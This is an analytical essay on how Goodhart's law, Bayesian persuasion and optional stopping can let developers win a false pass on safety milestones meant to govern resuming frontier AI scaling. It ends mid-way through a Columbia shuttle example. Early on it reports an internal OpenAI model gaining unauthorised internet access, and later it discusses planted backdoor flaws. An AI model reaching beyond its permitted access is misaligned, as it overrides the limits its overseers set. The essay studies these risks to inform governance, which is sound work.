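# Goodhart pressure on research milestones used as criteria for resuming AI scaling

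## Resumption criteria and Goodhart's law

Frontier AI scaling means making AI models more capable by training them with more computing power, more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). "Frontier" refers to the most capable current models and the companies that build them. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes scaling as the driver of recent progress in AI and also as a source of unwelcome surprises. A larger model can develop abilities that nobody intended or predicted, and some of them, such as finding security holes in software or helping someone develop a biological weapon, could do great harm.

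Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and, more recently, AI companies have proposed halting or slowing frontier scaling until the risks are under better control. Few of them want a permanent halt, so most proposals need a resumption criterion, a condition that must be met before scaling can go ahead again. Many of the suggested criteria are research milestones, such as a reliable way of detecting hidden defects in a model. Alaga and Schuett think a pause could cost a developer millions or even billions of dollars in revenue. A result that ends the pause is therefore worth roughly that much to the developer, meaning here the company or state that gains if scaling resumes. Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target, suggests that such a result will be a poorer guide to safety once money depends on it.

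### What a halt would stop, and why it needs an ending

Alaga and Schuett's scheme, now mainly of historical interest, was an early attempt to specify the conditions for both pausing and resuming work. Testers examine frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back similar models, restricts access to similar models already on the market and withholds related research. Other developers are told of the failure and do the same. Work resumes once the developer has analysed the problem, taken precautions and reached a "safety threshold".

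*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a much broader halt. MIRI holds that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would probably end in catastrophe if built with present methods. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs, and monitor runs above 10²². The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model close to the frontier at the time, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Existing models could keep running. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has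 been falling about threefold a year. After five years at that rate, the same cap would allow models as capable as those that take about 243 times as many operations to train today.

The halts that companies have so far imposed on themselves are narrower. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an internal model gained unauthorised access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, with extra safeguards and no internet access for frontier training. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would put off pre-training its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, as Business Standard reported in *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

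Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that broad restrictions give up the benefits of more capable AI, which leads most people who propose them to plan for an end. States considering a treaty also want a visible way out in case their view of the risks changes. Competition with rivals is another reason to plan for resumption. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026), who quotes him in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a pause as soon as possible, but even he would resume, as slowly as the race allowed, if negotiations failed and China seemed set on superintelligence regardless. Only the few authors who hold that nobody should ever build systems past a certain level can do without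 a resumption criterion.

### The kinds of rule

The most popular criterion is agreement among experts. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it and there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do so safely and keep it under control. One undated count puts the number of signatories at more than 71,000. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, denied that this was a ban in the usual sense and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The statement does not specify whose agreement counts, how much agreement makes a consensus, or who would announce that it had been reached.

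Scher and colleagues give more detail, though they call it open to debate. Their possible conditions for lifting restrictions are a strong field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) with a years-long record of solving problems, an "established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored development project. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. The draft also needs a person or body to decide whether the criterion has been met. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the fifteen articles, fundamental changes require the consensus of an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. If lifting the halt counts as such a change, the two governments with the most to gain from resuming would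 also decide whether resuming was safe.

A criterion can instead name a technical result. For their safety threshold, Alaga and Schuett suggest that a model which has failed its tests should have to pass a harder and more varied set before work restarts, and they leave the level of that bar to later research. Depending on the version of their scheme, the judge is the developer itself, the developers together, an outside auditor or a regulator. Finke sketches other possible criteria, based on mathematical proof that a system meets its safety requirements, a complete inventory of the internal concepts, or "features", that produce a model's outputs, or resistance to attack. For the last, he draws on tests of *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a safeguard against attempts to talk a model into giving harmful answers. Over a total of 3,000 hours, no tester extracted harmful output on all ten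 test questions, though testers succeeded on many single ones. In a later challenge open to anyone, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the first result had been a resumption criterion, a judge could have given a false pass by declaring it met while the danger remained.

A pause of fixed length avoids the need to measure anything. The open letter of March 2023 asked for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of about ten years, enforced by replacing ordinary AI chips with chips that can run existing models but cannot practically train new ones. Nautilus interviewed two of them in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. A date is hard to game, but reaching it is no evidence of safety. Finke adds that developers who were confident the pause would expire would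 spend it preparing for its end. Alaga and Schuett similarly worried that improvements made during a pause would accumulate and cause a sudden jump in capability afterwards.

Another rule would let scaling resume after a period without AI-related incidents. Incidents can at least be counted. Finke cites a tally of 370 in 2025, 211 of which the compilers attributed to malicious actors. But he considers the absence of incidents weak evidence, and he is surely right. The systems people fear most do not exist under a cap on training, so a few years without incidents would teach us little about what would happen if the cap were lifted.

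The remaining option is to write the rule later. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's research agenda of the previous spring, largely takes this approach. Under it, a halt could end once humanity has "justified confidence" that advanced development will not cause catastrophe, and most questions about the long moratorium can wait until more people are working on them. Finke proposes a procedure for writing the rule later, modelled on the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose parties committed to research on the ozone layer and agreed binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Under his plan, the restrictions would bind from the start and last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they might extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This default appears to favour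 parties that want to scale, since they could reject every proposed condition until the agreement ends.

The company pauses of 2026 fit none of these kinds. OpenAI resumed when it thought its safeguards were sufficient. Around the time of the announcement, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). These are resumption criteria of a sort, but each developer judges whether it has met its own criterion and has not published the test.

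### Finke's survey of treaties and conditions

Past treaties offer almost no precedent for resumption criteria. Finke examined nine agreements: the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear ban treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement, the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. None specifies exit criteria that would void the whole treaty. Their drafters instead wrote time limits, notice periods and rights of withdrawal, often on the ground of "extraordinary events", which allow a state to leave before the goal is met. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that way in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many signatories still do not recognise it. Part of the explanation may be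 that the drafters of treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention did not hope to resume the banned activity one day. Most advocates of an AI halt do want the halted work to resume eventually, so they need criteria for ending the halt.

Finke then rates each type of condition on four properties: accuracy (how well it captures whether the risks have been dealt with), verifiability (whether everyone can see that it has been met), sovereignty (how much freedom it leaves to the signatory states), and precedent (whether earlier treaties have used it successfully). He would weigh accuracy most, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

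| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| A quiet period without AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| One worldwide project to develop AI | Medium | Low | High | Low |
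| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Rule to be specified later | N/A | High | N/A | Medium |

These grades are one author's rough, qualitative judgement. Finke rates the precedent for having no condition as low in the text but medium in the table. The row "progress in preparedness" combines expert consensus with named technical results, although they can go wrong in quite different ways. That row also has the only "High" for accuracy, which seems generous. Finke wants an accurate condition to track the true risk under adversarial pressure, because he expects bodies with an economic stake to work hard at satisfying it whatever its purpose, and others to work at keeping the agreement in force. He does not show that any research milestone would still track the risk under that pressure.

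He does identify the underlying trade-off between accuracy and verifiability, which arises because progress in research is hard to establish unambiguously. The signatories care about whether the danger has passed, which no inspector can check, but an inspector can check whether the tool scored 100% on the agreed test. Negotiators who want a treaty that both sides can verify will therefore drift towards a measurable proxy for what they care about.

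### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist then advising the Bank of England, stated the law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Economists had found stable statistical relationships involving the money supply, and the authorities hoped to use them to steer the economy. Goodhart wrote that any such regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control. The relationships had held while no one was using them to influence people's behavior.

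The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar view of social statistics. In a 1979 paper on evaluating social programmes, he argued that the more heavily officials rely on a quantitative indicator, the more it is subject to corruption and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. In one of his examples, schools in Texarkana paid contractors according to how much they raised struggling pupils' test scores, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. The familiar wording is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Alaga and Schuett quote that sentence when discussing voluntary pauses. They warn that developers who test their own models may, intentionally or not, run the tests in ways that keep the models below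 the danger threshold.

Goodhart pressure is the incentive to satisfy a proxy without achieving what it stands for, and it grows with the reward for satisfying the proxy. A model safety test that only a few academics care about is under very little Goodhart pressure, but the same test would be under a great deal if a treaty made passing it the condition for resuming scaling.

### Four ways for one milestone to fail

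David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. The milestone "interpretability tools find every planted flaw in a test model" can illustrate all four. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. Researchers deliberately train flaws into a model, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, and a second team must find them all with its tools.

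Regressional Goodhart is selection on luck. A measured score M is the sum of true quality G and noise X, so anyone who picks the highest M picks partly for high X. If G and X are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected quality behind a score of m is

$$E[G \mid M=m] = m\,\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_X^2}$$

which is always less than m in the case of a good score. When noise varies as much as quality does, half of an impressive score is luck on average. Planted flaws give a cruder version. Suppose there are twenty, and a tool has a 90% chance of catching each. It will find all twenty about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If ten teams each bring an equally good tool and take independent tests, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 73%. The winning team has done nothing wrong, and its tool still misses one flaw in ten.

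In the extremal variant, the proxy reaches values at which its earlier relationship to the goal no longer holds. Among tools that find between a quarter and two-thirds of the flaws, a higher score may go with a better understanding of the model, but a criterion of finding every flaw lies outside that range. Perfect scores may occur mostly when the test model is small and its flaws are clear enough to write down. After resumption, developers would apply the tools to much larger models with flaws that nobody has described, and results from the middle of the range don't support that step.

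Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy correlates with a goal but does not cause it, so raising the proxy may not advance the goal. Finding planted flaws is a sign of safety because both depend on understanding how the model works. However, a team can raise its score without improving that understanding. For instance, planting a flaw takes extra training, which may leave a characteristic trace. A team whose tool detects that trace could find every planted flaw and sincerely believe it had made progress, but the tool would miss a flaw that arose by accident in ordinary training and left no such trace.

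The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law requires a second party with its own goal, in this case a developer that wants to resume scaling. The developer knows the milestone and may well have a say in which flaws the testers plant, how large the test model is, and how precisely a tool must locate a flaw to get credit for finding it. It can nudge each choice towards what its own tools already do well. In Manheim and Garrabrant's account, such a party aligns its goal with the measure and so breaks the link between the measure and everyone else's goal.

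The first three mechanisms can occur even when nobody stands to gain, but a large reward makes them all worse. It attracts more teams, which makes it more likely that one of them succeeds by luck, and it encourages teams to push for the last few points and settle for shortcuts. The fourth mechanism rarely occurs without a reward.

### Fraud, honest error and Goodhart pressure

Under Goodhart pressure, the tools can find all twenty flaws on the list, and the scoring program can count them correctly, yet the next large model contains a dangerous flaw of a kind that was never on the list. This differs from fraud, in which the tools find seventeen flaws and the developer reports twenty, and from honest error, in which a bug in the scoring program counts three flaws twice and nobody notices.

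Auditing and replication work well against the first two problems. An audit of the records will catch the three invented results, and a second laboratory that repeats the test will probably catch the bug. But if the test doesn't measure safety, a second laboratory will get twenty out of twenty again, and everyone will become more confident in a misleading result.

Honest errors and pressure from developers also differ in direction. Honest errors are not particularly likely to favour the developer. Some will produce a false pass and others a false fail, in which the judge declares the criterion unmet although the danger has been dealt with. Pressure from developers makes false passes more likely, especially when they have more to gain from resuming. A single result will rarely show whether honest error or pressure is responsible, but a series of results might, if nearly all the mistakes discovered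 later favoured resuming.

The boundary between Goodhart pressure and fraud is less clear. A developer that suspects the test is too easy and keeps quiet has reported nothing false. For the judge, knowing whether the developer acted in bad faith is less useful than knowing how many tools the teams tried before one passed, who chose the flaws, and how much money depended on the result. Bad faith is slow to establish, and a false pass is equally dangerous without it.

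## Why money distorts the evidence for a milestone

Whoever judges a resumption criterion will rarely produce the evidence for it. Most of it will come from the developer, who wants the criterion to be met. Four premises together give reason to expect that the evidence will favour a pass.

1. Resuming is worth far more to the developer than the research needed to reach the milestone costs.
2. The developer produces most of the evidence the judge sees, or controls how others produce it.
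3. The milestone is a proxy, so a method can reach it while the danger remains.
4. The judge cannot cheaply look past the proxy to the danger itself.

A developer in this position will look for anything that raises its chance of passing. Some of those things make models safer. Others, which are often cheaper, only make the milestone easier to reach, but the judge sees a pass in either case.

Two of the premises fail for a load test on a bridge. The builder wants the bridge open and may well run the test, but lorries parked on the deck weigh as much as lorries driving across it, and any inspector can watch. The surest way to pass is therefore to build a strong bridge. Nobody has an equivalent test for an AI model more capable than any yet built.

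### What a pass is worth

Alaga and Schuett's estimate of what a pause would cost a developer includes only lost revenue. Resuming would also let the developer use its idle training chips and restore its chance of staying ahead of rivals. Suppose, for illustration, that resuming a year sooner is worth $10 billion to a developer and the research towards the milestone costs $200 million. Raising the chance of passing by one percentage point is then worth $100 million, half the research budget.

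An extra percentage point in the chance of meeting the milestone is worth the same to a developer whether it comes from building a better tool or from persuading the judge to accept a smaller test model. A developer with $10 billion at stake would therefore give up expected profit if it hired only scientists, and no lawyers or lobbyists to work on the wording of the criterion.

### How sure the judge should be

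Let *p* be the probability that scaling is now safe, *B* the benefit to the public of resuming when it is safe, and *L* the loss from a false pass. If staying halted counts as zero, resuming has an expected value of *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*. The judge should resume only if that is positive, which means

$$p > \frac{L}{L+B}$$

If a false pass would do 99 times as much harm as a correct pass would do good, the judge needs to be more than 99% sure. At 95%, resuming has an expected value of 0.95*B* − 0.05 × 99*B*, or −4*B*, where *B* is the benefit of a correct pass. If the loss is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 90%, and if the two are equal, it is 50%.

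Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, use the same threshold in an economic model of drug regulation. They call it the "myopic cutoff" because it suits an evaluator who must decide immediately. An evaluator who can wait for more research without paying for it will hold out for stronger evidence.

The developer's threshold is usually lower than the public's, even when the developer bears some of the loss. If it collects the same reward whether or not scaling turns out to be safe, its threshold is zero, so it wants to resume at any *p*. Whenever *p* falls between the two thresholds, the developer gains by making the judge more confident than the facts warrant.

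### A misleading test without a lie

People judging evidence can know that it was gathered to persuade them and still be persuaded. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a courtroom judge. Both start out believing that a defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and whom to question, and must report the results in full. By choosing the best investigation for his purpose, he can get a conviction 60% of the time, even though the judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

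The same arithmetic works for a milestone. Suppose a new safety method has a 30% chance of really working, and the judge will resume scaling at 90% confidence. A perfect test would pass the method 30% of the time. The developer instead proposes a test that a working method always passes and a defective one passes once in 21 attempts. The chance of a pass is then

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{1}{21} = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

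and 0.3 of that third comes from methods that work, which is exactly 90%. The judge, reasoning correctly, resumes. One pass in ten is false.

A lower bar gives the developer much more room.

| Judge's bar | Defective methods that pass | Chance of a pass | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 in 7 | 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 1 in 21 | 33.3% | 10% |
| 99% | 1 in 231 | 30.3% | 1% |

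Under the developer's best test, the chance of a pass is always the starting probability divided by the bar. That test leaves the judge either certain that the method is defective or just confident enough to resume. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, requires the judge's possible beliefs after the test, weighted by their likelihood, to average to the belief before it. With a starting probability of 30% and a bar of 90%, the method passes a third of the time, because a third of the time at 90% and two-thirds at zero averages to 30%.

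The developer's test leaves the public no better off than if the judge had refused every application. A 90% bar implies that a false pass does nine times as much harm as a correct pass does good. Correct passes bring an average benefit of 0.3*B*, and false passes bring an average loss of 0.033 × 9*B*, which is also 0.3*B*. A perfect test would have been worth 0.3*B*, but the false passes allowed by the developer's design cancel all of it. However, the test never produces a false fail, since every working method passes.

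A developer would argue about the details of a test rather than openly propose that one defective method in 21 should pass. Suppose the milestone is to find every planted flaw, and a working tool always does so, while a defective one has an 85% chance of finding each flaw. With nineteen planted flaws, the defective tool passes about 4.6% of the time, and a pass leaves the judge just over 90% sure that the tool works, which meets the bar. With six, it passes about 38% of the time, and a pass leaves the judge only 53% sure. The number of flaws looks like a technicality, and a developer could defend six on grounds of cost.

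In the bottom row of the table, a judge who insists on 99% confidence leaves the developer almost nothing to gain. Robertson studies a judge who weighs a wrongful conviction more heavily than a just verdict, and finds that persuasion still benefits the prosecutor however extreme this aversion is, provided the prosecutor does not underestimate it. A test that brings the judge to 90% is useless if she requires 99%. Strictness therefore helps, but only if the judge knows how often defective methods pass. If she believes one in 21 pass when three in seven do, she will be 90% confident after a pass when she should be 50% confident. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge never makes that mistake, because she knows exactly how the investigation works. A judge of AI safety research would have to find out how often defective methods pass, and for a kind of defect that nobody has yet seen, that rate may be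 unknown to everyone.

There is little evidence on how real evaluators cope. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, participants playing researchers could use private information to pick samples that would win approval. They manipulated the selection much as theory predicted, and being able to do so always benefited them. Those playing evaluators departed significantly from the theory's predictions. A theory that assumes perfectly rational evaluators therefore seems to predict developers' behavior better than evaluators' behavior.

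Kamenica and Gentzkow's result assumes that the sender commits to a test and then reports whatever it finds. They consider this realistic where the design is public, as with clinical trials that researchers must register before enrolling patients. The commitment may not be necessary, since *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) constructs an equilibrium with the same outcome for a sender who cannot bind itself. In that equilibrium, the receiver punishes the sender for showing any evidence other than the result of the expected test, so the sender does best to run that test and show the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication, even one that allows lying, would serve the sender better if the receiver understands the game. A developer that can choose the test therefore loses very little by reporting honestly.

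### Research that stops at the bar

Henry and Ottaviani reach a similar result without any clever test design. Their developer (the "informer") pays for research as it proceeds, and everyone sees the results as they arrive, so the shared belief rises with good results and falls with bad ones. If the developer may apply for approval only once, it continues until the belief reaches the judge's cutoff, then stops and applies. It gives up if the belief falls so low that further research is not worth the cost.

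As the costs of research and delay fall towards zero, the chance of approval approaches the starting probability divided by the cutoff, as in the table above. The developer only needs to control when the research stops. The harm is limited because the judge sees every result, including the bad ones. A developer that tested repeatedly in private could do much more damage.

When research is free and nobody minds waiting, a judge who commits to a standard in advance will demand full information, which prevents both false passes and false fails. But when research costs money, the developer pays for evidence that the judge uses, so a demanding judge makes the developer give up too early on products that might have turned out to be good. Henry and Ottaviani conclude that when research is expensive enough, society does better to leave the developer in charge, even though this allows false passes.

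That conclusion probably doesn't carry over to frontier AI. Because the prize is assumed to be far larger than the research bill, a halted developer is much closer to the case of free research, and a developer hoping for $10 billion will not walk away because the judge asks for another $20 million of experiments. Delay still does harm, since the public also waits for the benefits. But Henry and Ottaviani measure welfare by adding the developer's gains to the evaluator's, and the developer's profit is a small part of that sum when a false pass could do 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

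Another of their results does seem useful here. A judge who can always ask for more will demand more than a judge who has promised a fixed standard. The developer expects this and does less research, so both sides are better off with the promise. A judge of AI milestones who kept raising the bar whenever a developer approached it would discourage the safety research that the halt was meant to produce.

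### The work nobody measures

So far we have assumed that the developer has one method and one test, but in practice it can choose among many kinds of safety work, and the milestone covers only some of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this problem in employment contracts. One of their examples is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop fostering curiosity, creative thinking, and writing in favour of the basic skills in the exam.

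A simple version of their model shows why the opponents had a point. An agent divides effort between a measured task, *t*₁, and an unmeasured one, *t*₂, and earns α for each unit of measured output. If tiredness depends only on total effort, the agent's payoff is

$$\alpha t_1 - C(t_1+t_2)$$

Moving an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one adds α to the agent's pay and makes the work no harder, so an agent who cares only about pay moves every hour, even if α is tiny. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the employer's best contract may be a fixed wage that doesn't depend on measured performance, even when the measurements are good. In general, the harder it is to measure the other things an employer wants, the weaker the reward for the measurable part should be.

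A resumption criterion attaches a very large reward to whatever the milestone measures. If the milestone is finding planted flaws, a laboratory has a strong incentive to move its best people onto planted flaws and away from other work, such as looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to plant. Like a fixed wage, a pause that ends on a fixed date does not distort the choice of research, but it gives a developer no reason to do any safety research.

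Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in a second, and give strong incentives only in the first. A halt could work similarly if developers pursued the milestone while a separate group on fixed salaries looked for what the milestone missed. This would help only if the judge considered that group's findings, which developers would have good reason to resist.

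### How much can hang on one unmeasured number

The milestones discussed so far are at least testable. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines proposals to slow AI down and finds that they depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

Gan models a laboratory that divides a growing supply of computing power between customers, capability research, and safety research. A regulator makes two promises. The rate of catastrophe will never exceed about 4.9% a month, which is 1.6% for each of three companies, and no level of capability will arrive more than a year later than it would have at full speed. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces the danger:

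$$\text{rate of catastrophe} = \text{rate without protection} \times e^{-S}$$

In Gan's scenario, the most capable model, without protection, is about 57 times over the limit, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If all computing power goes to that research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the total is 17.2 months. The developer has 30 months: 18 at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay.

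All of this assumes that safety research is as productive as Gan supposes. If it is less than 0.57 times as productive, the halvings do not fit into 30 months and no rule can keep both promises. At 0.69 times, one schedule works. The laboratory does only safety research for a year, then follows its original development path with a much smaller share of its computing power, which has grown in the meantime. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have had over five years. At the assumed productivity, the smallest loss under a schedule of this type is 4.1%.

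The assumed productivity of safety research comes from the judgement of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. The group puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% at full speed, and at about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats the second case as a twelve-month pause and calculates that, to lower the chance from 75% to 40%, each month of safety research at the usual level of effort must remove 8.3% of all later danger. Gan acknowledges that these figures are judgements rather than estimates, and the model assumes that the laboratory obeys the rules. Many people think 75% is far too high, but a lower figure leaves the 0.57 and 0.69 unchanged if the ceiling comes down in proportion.

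Gan does not consider who would supply the evidence about productivity. Most of it would come from the developers' own laboratories, so it is fairly safe to infer that the productivity figure would come under the same pressure as any milestone. Amodei already claims that current models make safety research much more productive, which Gan treats as grounds for hope but not as a figure to regulate by. A developer that persuaded the regulator to accept 1.0 instead of 0.69 would cut the five-year cost from 13% to 4.1%. Over the first two years, which may matter more to investors, the cost would fall from 100% to about 50%.

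If the true figure were 0.69, Gan's equations imply that the cheaper schedule would leave the final model with a rate of catastrophe more than four times the ceiling, even though the developer had followed every rule. The regulator would also struggle to detect the error because, as Gan notes, safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research, and a developer can count doubtful projects as whichever suits it. Other numbers are uncertain too. If half of what researchers learn from today's models stops being useful for stronger ones, the year-of-safety-first schedule needs more than the assumed productivity to work at all.

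### Developers would die too

One objection is that executives and their families would also die in a catastrophe that killed everyone, so they should strongly want to avoid a false pass. The persuasion example supports this objection. A developer that would be worse off resuming with a defective method, even with the profits, would not want a test that passes defective methods. If testing were free, it would choose a perfect test.

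But a defective method rarely means certain death. Suppose it leaves a 5% chance of catastrophe, and the public weighs a catastrophe 2,000 times as heavily as the benefit of resuming. Resuming with a defective method is then worth 1 − 0.05 × 2,000 = −99 to the public, which matches the earlier case of *L* = 99*B*. An executive who stands to become very rich or to make history might weigh his own death only ten times as heavily as the prize. Resuming is then worth 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to him, so he wants to resume. He again benefits most from a test that passes as many defective methods as the judge will tolerate.

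The two ratios differ so much because the executive takes a large share of the benefit and a tiny share of the loss. As Finke notes, the danger falls on all of humanity, not only on the states that develop AI. Competition lowers the executive's ratio further, because if he expects a rival to resume anyway, he will face most of the risk whatever he does. Some dangers, such as a pathogen that kills a million people on another continent, might not threaten him at all. Executives may also sincerely believe that the risk is closer to 0.1% than to 5%, and people who believe this are more likely to end up running an AI company.

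A judge who moves closer to the developer's view is no safer from distorted evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can reduce the information that passes between them. In the table above, lowering the judge's bar from 90% to 50% moves the judge closer to the developer, who responds with a weaker test.

### Reputation

Honest reporting doesn't prevent false passes, which weakens the other common objection, that a developer would stay honest for fear of losing the trust of regulators and customers if caught passing off a bad method. Reputation does discourage false reports, and Kamenica and Gentzkow list it among the things that can hold a sender to the procedure it has announced. But the prosecutor in their example reports everything truthfully and still gets innocent people convicted. A developer can likewise report every result truthfully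 and have a false-pass rate of 10% or 50%.

Reputation would help only if developers lost standing when their methods failed after passing, whether or not they had lied. Henry and Ottaviani mention that their model can accommodate reputational or legal losses. Whether such losses would be enough depends on their size and the chance of discovery. If a false pass brings a developer $10 billion and discovery would cost it $30 billion, it still comes out ahead on average unless the chance of discovery is above one in three. A failure might take years to show, by which time the people who chose the test may have left, and it would be hard to prove that six flaws had been too few. A failure that killed everyone would carry no reputational penalty at all.

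Reputation would be a better check on developers if they had to seek approval often. Finke imagines a cap on training that rises in a series of small steps. A developer whose method failed at a modest level of capability would then face a sceptical judge at the next step, while most of the gains from scaling still depended on approval. If a single decision lifts the whole halt, the judge has nothing left to withhold from a developer whose method later fails.

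## Declaring success early

A developer that has no say over the test can still choose when to announce the result. Declaring success early means deciding to resume before the evidence that the criterion demands exists. This differs from a false pass because the danger may already be gone. Suppose a criterion demands 90% confidence that scaling is safe, and the judge lets the developer resume at 60%. She will be right more often than wrong, so most decisions like this will look fine afterwards, and a few that ended well are weak evidence that they were wise. At a 90% bar, a false pass does nine times as much harm as a correct pass does good, so resuming at 60% has an expected value of 0.6*B* − 0.4 × 9*B*, or −3*B*, where *B* is again the benefit of a correct pass.

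A developer can declare success early by stopping its tests as soon as the results look good. A judge can allow a restart before all the conditions are met, and a government can drop a condition altogether.

### Stopping when the results look good

Optional stopping is the practice of checking results repeatedly and stopping once they look favorable. Suppose a developer tests whether a new training method changes how often a model breaks its rules, using a conventional statistical test with a 5% false positive rate. If the method has no effect and the developer checks once, after 1,000 trials, it has a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect. If it checks after every 200 trials and stops at the first positive result, the chance is about 14%. With ten checks it is about 19%. *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969) provides these figures. Each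 check is another opportunity for a false positive, and a developer that stops during a lucky streak never collects the results that would have ended it. With no limit on the number of checks, the developer will eventually get a positive result even if the method has no effect.

The five looks in this example share most of their data, since the results at 400 trials include the first 200. Collecting new data for each test makes a false positive more likely. The chance of at least one is about 23% with five separate tests and about 40% with ten.

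Those percentages apply to methods that do nothing. A judge wants to know how likely it is that a method which passed really works, and that also depends on how promising it was beforehand. Suppose the method has a 20% chance of working, a working method passes the test 90% of the time, and a defective one passes 5% of the time. After a single test and a single pass, the chance that it works is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.05} \approx 82\%$$

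Now suppose the developer takes ten independent tests and shows the judge only the best result. A working method is almost certain to pass at least once, and a defective one will do so 40% of the time, so the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.40} \approx 38\%$$

The judge sees one genuine pass in both cases. If she assumes it was the only attempt, she will be 82% confident when she should be 38%.

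She would have corrected her mistake if she had seen the missing results. A working method fails one test in ten, so one pass and nine failures almost certainly means that the method is defective. Knowing only the number of attempts would also help a lot. If the developer stops at its first pass and admits that this was the second attempt, the chance that the method works is 32%. If it was the third attempt, the chance is 5%.

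A developer might reply that it improved the method after each failure, so the earlier results concern a different method. Sometimes this is a good reply. If each attempt involved a new idea with its own 20% chance of working, then the one that passed has an 82% chance of working no matter how many others failed. If the developer only adjusted a setting or two, the earlier failures still count against the latest version. The judge has to decide how much the tenth version differs from the first, and the developer will always prefer to call it new. Reusing the same test questions makes the problem worse, because the developer can fix exactly what the last attempt got wrong and nothing else.

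This problem doesn't arise in Henry and Ottaviani's model of drug approval, because the judge sees every result. If she updates correctly on all of them, her 90% confidence is justified regardless of why the developer stopped. Optional stopping causes errors when the judge doesn't know about failed attempts, or when she treats a result as coming from a single planned test although the developer has checked ten times. Statisticians have stopping rules for a planned number of checks, but those rules also require someone to count the checks.

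### Flying the Shuttle with three conditions unmet

In February 2003 the Space Shuttle *Columbia* broke up during reentry, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and punctured the left wing. The accident investigation board made 29 recommendations and marked 15 of them as conditions for flying again. NASA agreed to meet those 15 and appointed an outside group, led by former astronauts Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, to check whether it had.

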